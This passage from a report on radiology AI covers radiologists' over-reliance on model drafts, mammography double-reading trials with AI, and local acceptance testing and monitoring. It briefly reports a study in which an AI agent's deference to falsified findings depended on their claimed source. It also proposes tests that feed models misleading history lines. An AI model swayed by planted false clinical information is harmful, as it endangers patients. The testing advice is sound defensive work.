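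The largest reported improvement in quality comes from Aidoc's preliminary evaluation of its drafting software, First Read. Specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones had involved the software, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). With the software, there were 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports, leaving 24. This is encouraging, but Aidoc sells imaging AI and released the figures itself, and we can't tell from an overall rate how many of the remaining discrepancies came from the drafts.

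Suppose, for example, that radiologists working alone miss a finding on 40 of 1,000 X-rays. With a model's draft reports in view, they catch 28 of those findings but miss 18 others that they would have reported on their own, because the drafts omitted them. Their total misses fall from 40 to 30. A comparison of final reports would correctly show an improvement, but it would hide the 18 new misses, which a better way of presenting the drafts might prevent.

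To measure how often errors carry over, researchers could have independent radiologists identify the errors in each draft, then calculate the share that remain in the final reports. They would also need to know how often radiologists make the same errors without a draft. There would be plenty of errors to study. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers judged that 18.5% of AI reports missed a finding, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' reports.

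### Where the time goes

Some other reported time savings are larger. The chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies told Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, that the company had found efficiency gains of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays across eight million reports. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study, found that the median time to produce a chest X-ray report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays.

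AI often seems to shorten reading time most when its output is "normal". The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced reading time only when it found no abnormality, from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Radiologists could therefore be spending the least time on X-rays where the AI has missed an abnormality.

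But a short reading time doesn't by itself show carelessness. Radiologists in an earlier experiment spent only 8–10 seconds on a normal X-ray when they expected few abnormal ones, so much of the time a draft saves is probably dictation time. Reading faster also doesn't always mean finding less. In another study in the same review, preliminary reports cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) from 84.3% to 90.8%. One of that study's authors worked for the developer.

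### Who gains, and why the gains can disappoint

Less experienced readers are often easier to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, saw AI feedback and could then change their answers:

| Group | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |

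Students gained about as much as the whole group from correct feedback but lost twice as much from wrong feedback. At these rates, the AI would have to be right more than 26% of the time (4.8 / (4.8 + 13.4)) for its feedback to help the whole group, and more than 42% of the time to help students. Most products should easily exceed both figures, though perhaps not in the unusual cases where readers most need help.

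More experience also made the pathologists rely less on the model. This protects readers from bad advice but can also make them reject good advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that their experts were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the suggestions were correct. This reluctance is one reason an accurate reader can gain less than expected from an accurate model.

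Another reason is that the reader and the model look at the same image and may find the same things difficult. Suppose each typically misses the true tumour percentage by 14 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their two estimates will typically miss by about 10 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average will typically miss by about 12.5 points, so more than half of the improvement from averaging is lost. A reader who treats the model's agreement as independent confirmation will also become too confident.

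A changed answer doesn't show whether the reader looked at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they were about as likely to have noticed a finding that the AI highlighted as to have trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, and confidence gained that way isn't based on new evidence from the image.

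### Reading order

Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, advise radiologists to form their own impression before looking at a computer's findings. Elmore and colleagues give similar advice about clinical histories. Neither recommendation comes from an experiment that compared the two reading orders.

Committing to an answer before seeing the model's doesn't remove the influence of wrong output. It may reduce that influence, but the available studies can't settle whether it does. In the study with students, participants answered before they saw the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback still reduced their accuracy. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study had also made their own estimates two weeks earlier, yet in their final estimates they gave the model's nearly as much weight as their own (0.44 against 0.55).

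Reading the image before seeing the model's answer could also have a drawback. When Berbaum and colleagues tested clinical histories, radiologists benefited much more from a correct history before viewing the X-ray than afterwards, probably because it guided their search. A correct mark from the model might not lose its value this way, since it still shows the radiologist where to look. A draft report that mentions only "a possible fracture" gives less guidance and might be more useful at the start. An experiment comparing the two orders would need both correct and wrong output in each, because a test with only wrong output would favour reading alone first.

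### Location, confidence and warnings

Some evidence supports showing the location of a suspected finding. In one of Bernstein and colleagues' sessions, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the model's output was "abnormal". Radiologists found more cancers when the output was correct, and when it was wrongly "normal" they missed 20.7% of cancers instead of 33.0% (P = 0.04). The fall in false alarms was not statistically significant.

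The improvement on X-rays wrongly labelled "normal" is odd, because those X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so familiarity with the images or the task could also explain the improvement.

Showing the model's confidence has less support. Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Probabilities could help if they were reliable, but those from vision-language models may not be. Lotfinia and colleagues found that these models were more confident in answers that did not depend on the visible finding. Showing their confidence could then encourage radiologists to trust the wrong answers.

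General warnings don't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that each system had an area under the curve above 0.85, which implies that it makes mistakes, but this didn't prevent the errors either. A warning about overall accuracy doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. A specific warning, such as "this model often misses rib fractures", might work better because the radiologist would know where to look.

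Whether advice is labelled as human or machine may matter little to doctors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced doctors' accuracy whatever the label. The 2026 paper ran a similar test on an AI agent and found that its deference did depend on the supposed source, although the comparison was less well controlled. A department that uses a second model to check the first can't assume that the second will treat advice from different sources alike.

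Radiologists may also be less willing to disagree with a model when its result is kept on file. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the patient's record would include the AI result, and in another that it would not. On X-rays wrongly labelled "abnormal", radiologists recommended a CT 86.0% of the time when they thought the record would include the result and 80.5% when they thought it would not (P = 0.03). On X-rays wrongly labelled "normal", the miss rates were 33.0% and 26.7% respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant.

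Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions, but a permanent record of the AI's answer may instead make them feel accountable for disagreeing with it. Deleting the output would make later errors harder to investigate. Departments could keep it and also save the reading the radiologist made beforehand, so that a reviewer could see when the radiologist had changed a correct reading after seeing the output.

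## Arranging double reading by a radiologist and a model

A radiologist who can see a model's answer may follow it even when it is wrong. Double reading can avoid this if the radiologist and the model interpret the same examination separately and a rule settles their disagreements. Double reading helps only when the two miss different things, because a finding that both miss causes no disagreement.

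### How much a second reader can add

Suppose 60 women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and a radiologist and a model each miss 20% of the cancers. The radiologist alone would miss 12. If the two readers' errors are independent, both miss 4% of the cancers (0.2 × 0.2), or 2.4 of the 60. If cancers that are hard for one reader tend to be hard for the other, the share is larger:

share missed by both = 0.2 × 0.2 + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8

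With an error correlation of 0.5, the share is 12%, or 7.2 cancers.

A cancer that only the model flags must also get through arbitration, the step in which a further reader or a panel settles a disagreement. Suppose the arbitrators dismiss 30% of these cancers but keep every cancer the radiologist flagged:

| Cancers (of 60) | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the radiologist | 12 | 12 |
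| Missed by both readers | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Flagged only by the model | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Dismissed at arbitration | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Missed in the end | 5.3 | 8.6 |

The second reading prevents more than half of the radiologist's misses if the two readers' errors are independent, but only slightly more than a quarter if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

A less accurate second reader can therefore be the better choice. A model that missed 25% of the cancers, but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.2 with the radiologist's, would leave 5.1 cancers missed by both readers instead of 7.2.

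### Double reading by two people

Double reading of mammograms is standard in more than 27 European countries and in Japan and Australia, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. With arbitration, it raises the number of cancers found by 6–15% while keeping recalls (women called back for further tests) low. In the example above, the second reading raises the number of cancers found from 48 to 51.4 (7%) if the readers' errors are correlated and to 54.7 (14%) if they are independent. Both increases fall within the measured range, so we can't tell from that range how far two people's errors overlap.

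Double-reading rules vary from place to place. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe five British screening services. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Three of the five sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other two sent every mammogram that either reader wanted to recall.

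*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examines a Danish programme in which both readers work blinded. The most experienced screening radiologist, who may have been one of the two readers, settles disagreements knowing both decisions. In German programmes, the two original readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference.

These rules affect which expectation-driven misreadings go uncorrected. A second reader who knows that a colleague found nothing has a reason to expect nothing, much like a radiologist who has read an earlier normal report. Blinding the second reader prevents this only until arbitration, and an arbitrator who was also one of the readers has already judged the case.

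### Whether radiologists and AI miss the same cancers

Most studies can't count the cancers that both the radiologist and the model miss. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Together they found 269 cancers. The two radiologists missed 19 of these and the AI missed 23. These two groups could not overlap, because nobody investigated a woman whose mammogram all three readers had called normal.

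Longer follow-up reveals some of the shared misses. Some are interval cancers, which cause symptoms and are diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one. Others are found at the next screening. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months after screening and tested a Google system on their original mammograms. The system flagged 25% of the 336 interval cancers and marked the precise site in 58% of those, or about 15% of all interval cancers.

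The same system's results at two of the services, both in London, allow a rough estimate of the error correlation. The AI alone flagged about 61% of the cancers found during follow-up. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI and the first human reader together flagged 65%. The human reader therefore caught only about 11% of the cancers that the AI missed, although first readers across all five services flagged 44% of all cancers. If first readers did about as well in London, the correlation was roughly 0.5, as in the worked example.

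Much of this correlation probably comes from cancers that nobody could have seen. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues' *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%). Missing the other 82 cancers was not misreading by the definition used here, because the deciding evidence was not visible. Radiologists' and AI's errors may overlap less among visible cancers.

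AI seems to miss different cancers than a second human reader does. Kelly and colleagues found that, before arbitration, pairing the first reader with the AI would have caught 231 cancers that two human readers missed. The two human readers caught 40 that the first reader and the AI would have missed. One possible reason is that this AI received only the images, so an earlier report or a colleague's opinion could not affect its output.

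However, a newer version of a model can get better at finding cancers that radiologists already find without becoming a more useful second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%).

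### Four ways to add AI

The main trials have tested four arrangements. All of them used single-purpose detectors, and none used a vision-language model.

| Arrangement | What the radiologist sees, and when | Who settles disagreements | Expectation-driven misreadings that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of two readers | Nothing from the AI until arbitration | Radiologists who see the AI's marks | Arbitrators dismiss a correct flag because a colleague saw nothing |
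| AI chooses single or double reading | A risk score before reading, marks at the end | The radiologist, or a consensus meeting | The only reader misses a cancer in a mammogram labelled low-risk |
| Safety net | An alert, only after calling a suspicious mammogram normal | The radiologist, then a consensus conference | The radiologist rejects a correct alert |
| AI clears normal mammograms alone | Nothing, because no radiologist reads them | Nobody | Any cancer that the AI wrongly clears |

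ScreenTrustCAD tested the first arrangement in live screening, and Warren and colleagues tested it on past mammograms. MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, tested the choice between single and double reading. Its first full results were published in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and its interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The German study PRAIM tested a safety net (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

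The table compares screening with AI and standard double reading, with the AI result first:

| Study | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled | Interval cancers | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 55,581 | 4.7 v 4.5 | 2.8% v 2.9% | The design allows no comparison | 50% fewer |
| MASAI | 105,915 | 6.4 v 5.0 | 2.1% v 1.9% | 1.55 v 1.76 per 1,000 | 44% fewer |
| PRAIM | 461,818 | 6.7 v 5.7 | 3.7% v 3.8% | Not in the 2025 results | Same number |
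| Warren and colleagues | 45,602 | 7.8 v 7.6 | 3.9% v 4.2% | Recalled 8.8% v 5.9% of them at the original screening | 50% fewer |

The detection rates are not comparable between rows, because the programmes invite women of different ages at different intervals.

### AI as one of two readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's result during their first reading, so it could not influence that reading. If any reader flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and could see all the AI's marks and scores. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. They sent 21% more mammograms to discussion, but the discussions removed enough false alarms that recalls fell from 1,629 to 1,556.

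The radiologists in these discussions seem to have been harder to convince when only the AI had flagged something. The trial's totals allow a comparison:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist | 4,104 | 1,629 (40%) | 250 (15% of recalls) |
| Only the AI | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 (22% of recalls) |

The women recalled on the AI's flag alone were more likely to have cancer than the other women recalled. This suggests that the recall rate was low not just because many of the AI's flags were false, but also because the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on them. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the flag. This effect might be weaker in routine use, where only one colleague would have read the mammogram. The researchers planned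 a follow-up to look for interval cancers among the dismissed cases.

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add AI as a third reader, as *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes. In ScreenTrustCAD, this arrangement found the most cancers (269), but it required 46% more discussions than double reading by radiologists and saved no reading time.

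Replacing a radiologist with a model does not always raise detection. In an Australian cohort study, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, it slightly reduced the number of cancers found but cut reading volume by 41%.

### How often arbitrators overrule a correct flag

Earlier studies mostly simulated arbitration. Warren and colleagues instead asked 22 British mammogram readers, working in pairs, to settle 8,732 cases. About 60% came from pairing the original first reader with the Google system, and the rest from the two original human readers. The decisions affected no patients.

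Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage:

| Share flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | One person and AI, before | One person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Kelly and colleagues had calculated that replacing the second reader with this system would increase detection by 17.7% across their five services. When people arbitrated at two of those services, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

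The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time, and the other 80 were interval or next-round cancers. The AI had flagged about 105 interval or next-round cancers in total, so the arbitrators dismissed about three-quarters of its correct flags for this group. They dismissed a similar share of its false flags (2,307 of 3,124, or 74%). So for the cancers that people had originally missed, arbitration was no better than chance at separating the AI's correct flags from its false ones.

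If the dismissal rate in the worked example were 75%, the radiologist and model together would miss 9.6 cancers with independent errors and 10.8 with correlated ones, compared with 12 for the radiologist alone.

Arbitrators also dismissed about 60% of the interval and next-round cancers flagged by at least one reader when both first readers were human, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. These cancers were hard to see, and 93% of the cases the arbitrators considered had no cancer, so the arbitrators had good reason to expect a false alarm.

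Many of the AI's correct flags were also correct only by luck. Of the 84 overruled cancers whose location the researchers knew, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. In another 20 it marked the right place and at least one wrong one. In 24 it marked only the right place. These are the best candidates for expectation-driven misreading, but they may not qualify, because nobody tested whether other readers could see the cancer.

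Earlier mammograms probably contributed too. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the arbitrated cases involving AI. The arbitrators often reported that these images, which the AI had not analysed, had changed their decision. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. Warren and colleagues suggest building earlier images into the AI, although this may not help much by itself. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of another system, in which adding earlier scans did not significantly change accuracy.

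The extra arbitration also uses up some of the time saved. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, and report that reading time fell by 36% and 44%. But on that assumption, their counts give a fall of about a third at both centres, close to Kelly and colleagues' estimate of 32%.

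A different test can also settle a disagreement. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, doctors offered MRI to women whose mammograms radiologists had called normal but whose AI risk score was high. Women who had the MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure" (the trial's term), according to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. The trial's earlier paper, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, points out that dense breast tissue makes mammography less sensitive but does not affect MRI. Two arbitrators looking at the same mammogram would still face this limitation, which is one of mammography's main weaknesses.

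### Choosing between one reader and two

In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7% scored 10. The radiologists saw the score before they started reading, but the AI's marks stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on at the end. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

This arrangement uses expectation deliberately. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know how common cancer was among mammograms with each score, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. As in the experiments on rare disease, changing the radiologist's expectation should move their threshold. This expectation should be more useful than knowing only that cancer is rare, because it differs between patients and comes from evidence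 in the image.

A radiologist who expects to find nothing in a mammogram with a low score could miss a visible cancer, and no second radiologist reads these mammograms. If this had happened often, there should have been more interval cancers with AI than without, but there were 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, but a large increase is unlikely.

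Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and caused only seven more false alarms. Its sensitivity, meaning the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% (338 of 420), compared with 73.8% (262 of 355) without AI. This difference needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm.

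The gain can't have come from more double reading, because 93% of the mammograms had only one human reader. The score, the marks or both must have helped, but the trial tested them together, so it can't show which. Radiologists often overruled the software. It labelled 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and the researchers had told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of them.

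Many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### A safety net

In PRAIM, radiologists first read the mammogram without the AI's marks. If they called it normal and the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined. They could then change their answer or reject the alert.

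Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. They probably overstate this, because every mammogram had two human readers and the other reader may have flagged some of these cancers.

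The safety net is well suited to expectation-driven misreadings because the radiologist decides first, and the alert then gives them a specific reason to look again at one place. But radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and the 2025 results do not show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected later developed cancer. The safety net also cannot prevent a radiologist's false alarms, because it only responds when the radiologist has called a mammogram normal.

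PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and some used it mainly for mammograms it had already labelled normal. The AI group therefore started with fewer cancers. Before adjustment, its detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000, compared with 6.0 in the control group. Statistical adjustment changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on that adjustment being right. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

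Radiologists could see the "normal" label, which was not part of the safety net, before they read the mammogram, and it might have led them to miss cancers. Among mammograms with this label, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). But they sent almost the same share of these mammograms to a consensus conference in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), so the label does not seem to have made them less willing to flag a mammogram. Because there were few cancers and no random assignment, the difference in detection rates may not be an effect of the label.

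### Letting AI clear normal mammograms

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms labelled normal, which made up 57% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Vara is certified in Europe for this use.

If radiologists didn't read the cleared mammograms, some cancers would be missed. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these mammograms, about 1% of the group's total. If the label did make them less careful, the control group's rate gives a better estimate of about 36, or 2%. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study with a similar result for three-dimensional mammograms. Using AI scores to decide which scans radiologists read would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

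No radiologist reads the mammograms cleared this way, so a radiologist's expectations can't cause misreadings of them, but nobody can catch the AI's errors either. The remaining mammograms have a higher rate of cancer (about 16 per 1,000 in PRAIM instead of 6), which should make radiologists expect it slightly more often. Cancer would still be so rare that this probably wouldn't change their reading much.

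ScreenTrustCAD examined a related arrangement in which AI makes the only initial reading and radiologists discuss whatever it flags. The arrangement found 246 cancers, four fewer than two radiologists did, and nearly halved recalls, to 861. But in the study's discussions, radiologists could draw on two colleagues' readings, which they would not have if AI read alone.

A British trial enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing AI as a replacement for the second mammogram reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

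### What may carry over to vision-language models

The calculation of shared misses applies to any two readers. We can only infer how well a vision-language model would perform as one of them, and there are reasons to expect more difficulty than with mammogram detectors.

A model is useful as a second reader only if it reads the image before seeing the radiologist's report. In the MC-CXR test, misleading preliminary notes made models abandon most of their correct answers, so a model that sees the report first would probably repeat many of the report's mistakes. The same problem arises when a radiologist edits a model's draft, because the two readings are not independent.

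Whether to give the model the request form is a harder choice. The form usually makes a model more accurate, but a misleading request could sway the radiologist and the model in the same direction. As the worked example shows, a model that misses more findings can still be the better second reader if its errors are more independent of the radiologist's. A department could test the model with and without the form on past cases and choose the version that leaves fewer findings missed by both readers, rather than choosing by accuracy.

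False alarms may be the biggest practical obstacle. The AI in ScreenTrustCAD flagged 5.7% of mammograms, a rate its makers and users could adjust by moving a cut-off. In Gurram's test, Gemini 4 Argon reported a finding on 9% of healthy images when asked one question about each. If a department asked about ten findings per scan and each question had an independent 9% chance of a false alarm, 61% of healthy patients would have at least one. Arbitrators would soon come to expect false alarms, and might dismiss correct flags as often as the British readers did.

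Using the model as a safety net for a few findings seems the most promising arrangement to test first. The radiologist would complete the report, and the model would separately check the images for findings that radiologists often miss and that matter to the patient, such as a small pneumothorax or a fractured vertebra. The software would alert the radiologist only if the model detected a finding missing from the report, and would mark its location so the radiologist could check it quickly.

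If the radiologist rejects the alert, a colleague could arbitrate without knowing who had flagged the finding. Warren and colleagues could not hide the source, because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the human readers' opinions were on paper. A department could hide it by recording both in the same format, so that the arbitrator would not know that a colleague had already looked and seen nothing.

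## Accepting and monitoring a model in a clinic

After a hospital decides how a radiologist and a model will share the reading, it still has to find out whether the model works on its own patients. Published scores aren't enough, because they come from other hospitals' images and often from earlier versions of the model. A short local test can catch gross failures before the model affects anyone's care, but the hospital has to keep monitoring the model to catch failures the test misses.

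### An acceptance test on local cases

The department should test the product as installed. Hospital software may shrink the image, attach earlier reports or add its own instructions, and any of these can change the model's answer. The FDA similarly wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device and not just the foundation model inside it, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

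Four tests cover the main failures described in earlier sections. The limits in the last column are suggestions. A department should write down its chosen limits before it sees any results, because a failure is easy to excuse afterwards.

| Test | What the department does | What should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image | Sends ordinary requests with no image, or a blank one | The model describes any findings |
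| Opposite-label swap | Keeps the request but substitutes an X-ray with the opposite correct answer, with same-label swaps as a control | For any finding that matters, the swap specificity premium is not clearly above zero, or the model misses more than the department would accept from a radiologist |
| Rare anatomy and postoperative patients | Pairs each unusual scan with an ordinary one | The model describes absent structures as normal more often than radiologists who read the same scans blind |
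| False line in the history | Adds one wrong sentence to the request for an image that the model reads correctly without it | The sentence makes the model deny an urgent finding that radiologists consider decisive |

A hospital may still be able to use a model that fails a test. If the model writes reports even when it has received no image, the hospital can add software that checks for an image, then repeat the test. If the model fails on postoperative patients, the hospital can exclude them, provided its records identify them reliably.

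Postoperative patients are the easiest unusual cases to collect, because surgical records list everyone who has had a kidney, lung or breast removed. The department should run the model on each of these scans twice, once with the operation mentioned in the request and once without. If the model detects a missing kidney only when the request mentions the surgery, its safety depends on how carefully doctors fill in the request form.

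Some false lines should claim disease that is absent, and others should deny disease that is present. "Known right pneumothorax" on a normal X-ray tests whether the model reports disease that is absent, and "fracture excluded yesterday" on an X-ray with a visible fracture tests whether it omits disease. The second kind matters more for a model that drafts reports. The department should also run each case with a true line and with no line as controls.

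Draft reports need an extra step because they don't give a yes-or-no result. A radiologist who doesn't know which version of the input produced a draft should mark whether it lists the finding as present, lists it as absent or omits it. Omitting a finding that is present counts as a miss.

### How little a small test proves

Suppose the model passes all 60 cases in one of these tests. If its true failure rate were 5%, it would still have a 4.6% chance of doing so (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). A clean result therefore rules out failure rates much above 5%, by the usual 95% standard, but not rates below that. The general formula for *n* cases without a failure is:

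highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Cases, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

Finding some failures in a small test does not make the estimated failure rate more precise. If a model fails on 3 of 60 cases, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

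The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the model will process in the clinic. Sixty questions about ten patients provide much less evidence than one question about each of 60 patients. A department also should not pool its four tests and report that the model passed 240 cases, because a model that handles missing images perfectly may still fail when a kidney is missing.

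A small test is still worth running, because the failures it checks for can be very common. A model that fails 30% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 20 cases. But a model with a 1% failure rate has a 55% chance of passing all 60 cases, so only monitoring is likely to reveal failures that rare.

### A trial run that nobody acts on

After the acceptance test, the hospital can run the model on live examinations while hiding its output from everyone involved in care, a method called shadow deployment. This can reveal problems that a hand-picked set of cases leaves out, such as failed uploads and badly worded requests. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering shadow deployment as one way for manufacturers to confirm that a device works.

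It is also the last chance to measure how often the department's radiologists miss findings without the model, before they start reading with drafts in view.

A shadow run can't replace the acceptance test, because serious findings are rare in ordinary work. If a department takes 3,000 chest X-rays a month and 1% show a pneumothorax, a month-long run will include only 30 cases. Even if the model detects all 30, its true miss rate could be nearly 10%.

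### What to record and what to audit

Once the model is in use, the hospital should keep for each examination:

- the image as the model received it, after any shrinking
- all the text supplied with it, including the product's own instructions
- the version of the model and of the instructions
- the model's output, and when the radiologist first saw it
- the radiologist's own reading, if they recorded one beforehand
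- the final report

A reviewer needs these records to know what the model received and to rerun a case with one thing changed. If the model omitted a fracture, for example, the reviewer can remove the line "fracture excluded" from the input and see whether the fracture appears in the new draft.

Radiologists' edits are useful for monitoring the model, but the number of edits is ambiguous. If radiologists change fewer drafts each month, the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking them.

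When radiologists make fewer edits to a model's draft reports, a blind audit can help show why. Each month, the department draws a random sample of examinations, and a radiologist rereads the images without seeing the model's output or the final report. A third reader settles disagreements. If errors in the final reports fall along with edits, the drafts have probably improved, but if errors rise while edits fall, radiologists are probably relying on the drafts too much.

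Like the acceptance test, the audit needs enough cases to detect a change. Suppose 2% of final reports miss an important finding. A sample of 50 reports will contain about one such miss, and if the rate doubles it will contain about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over a year, 600 audited reports would contain about 12 misses at the old rate and 24 at the new one, which the department would probably notice.

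Auditing a larger share of abnormal reports than of normal ones provides more misses to learn from, but the department must then weight the results by how common each type of report is. Suppose 80% of reports are normal, and auditors check 300 normal and 300 abnormal ones. If they find misses in 2% of the normal reports and 4% of the abnormal ones, the overall rate is 2.4% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4%), not the 3% that a simple average would give.

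Later diagnoses are better evidence than a second reading. The hospital can match reports with later CT scans, biopsies, operations and return visits, and tell the radiologists what happened. A missed pneumothorax or fracture may be discovered within days, but a missed cancer can take years. Doctors also order more tests for patients whose reports raised a suspicion, so misses take longer to discover than false alarms. A low count of proven misses in the first year is therefore only weak evidence that few occurred.

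Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University (NYU), told MedTech Dive that academic centres such as NYU do much of their own checking of AI tools. Owens thinks vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but says from experience that this doesn't always happen.

### Retesting after every update

The department should repeat the acceptance test after any update to the model or its prompt. Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model, since even the order of the answer options can affect accuracy.

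Before installing an update, the hospital should compare the old and new versions case by case. If both pass 54 of 60 cases, the new version may still have corrected five old failures and introduced five others. If the new failures are all small pneumothoraces, the hospital should not install the update, even though the total hasn't changed.

If a product depends on a model that another company hosts, that company may change the model without telling the product's manufacturer. The FDA has asked for comments on how manufacturers should detect such changes. In 2024, the consultancy Innolitics proposed to the agency that they rerun a fixed test every night, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A hospital could do the same with a few dozen cases, and its contract could require advance notice of changes and give it the right to stay on an old version.

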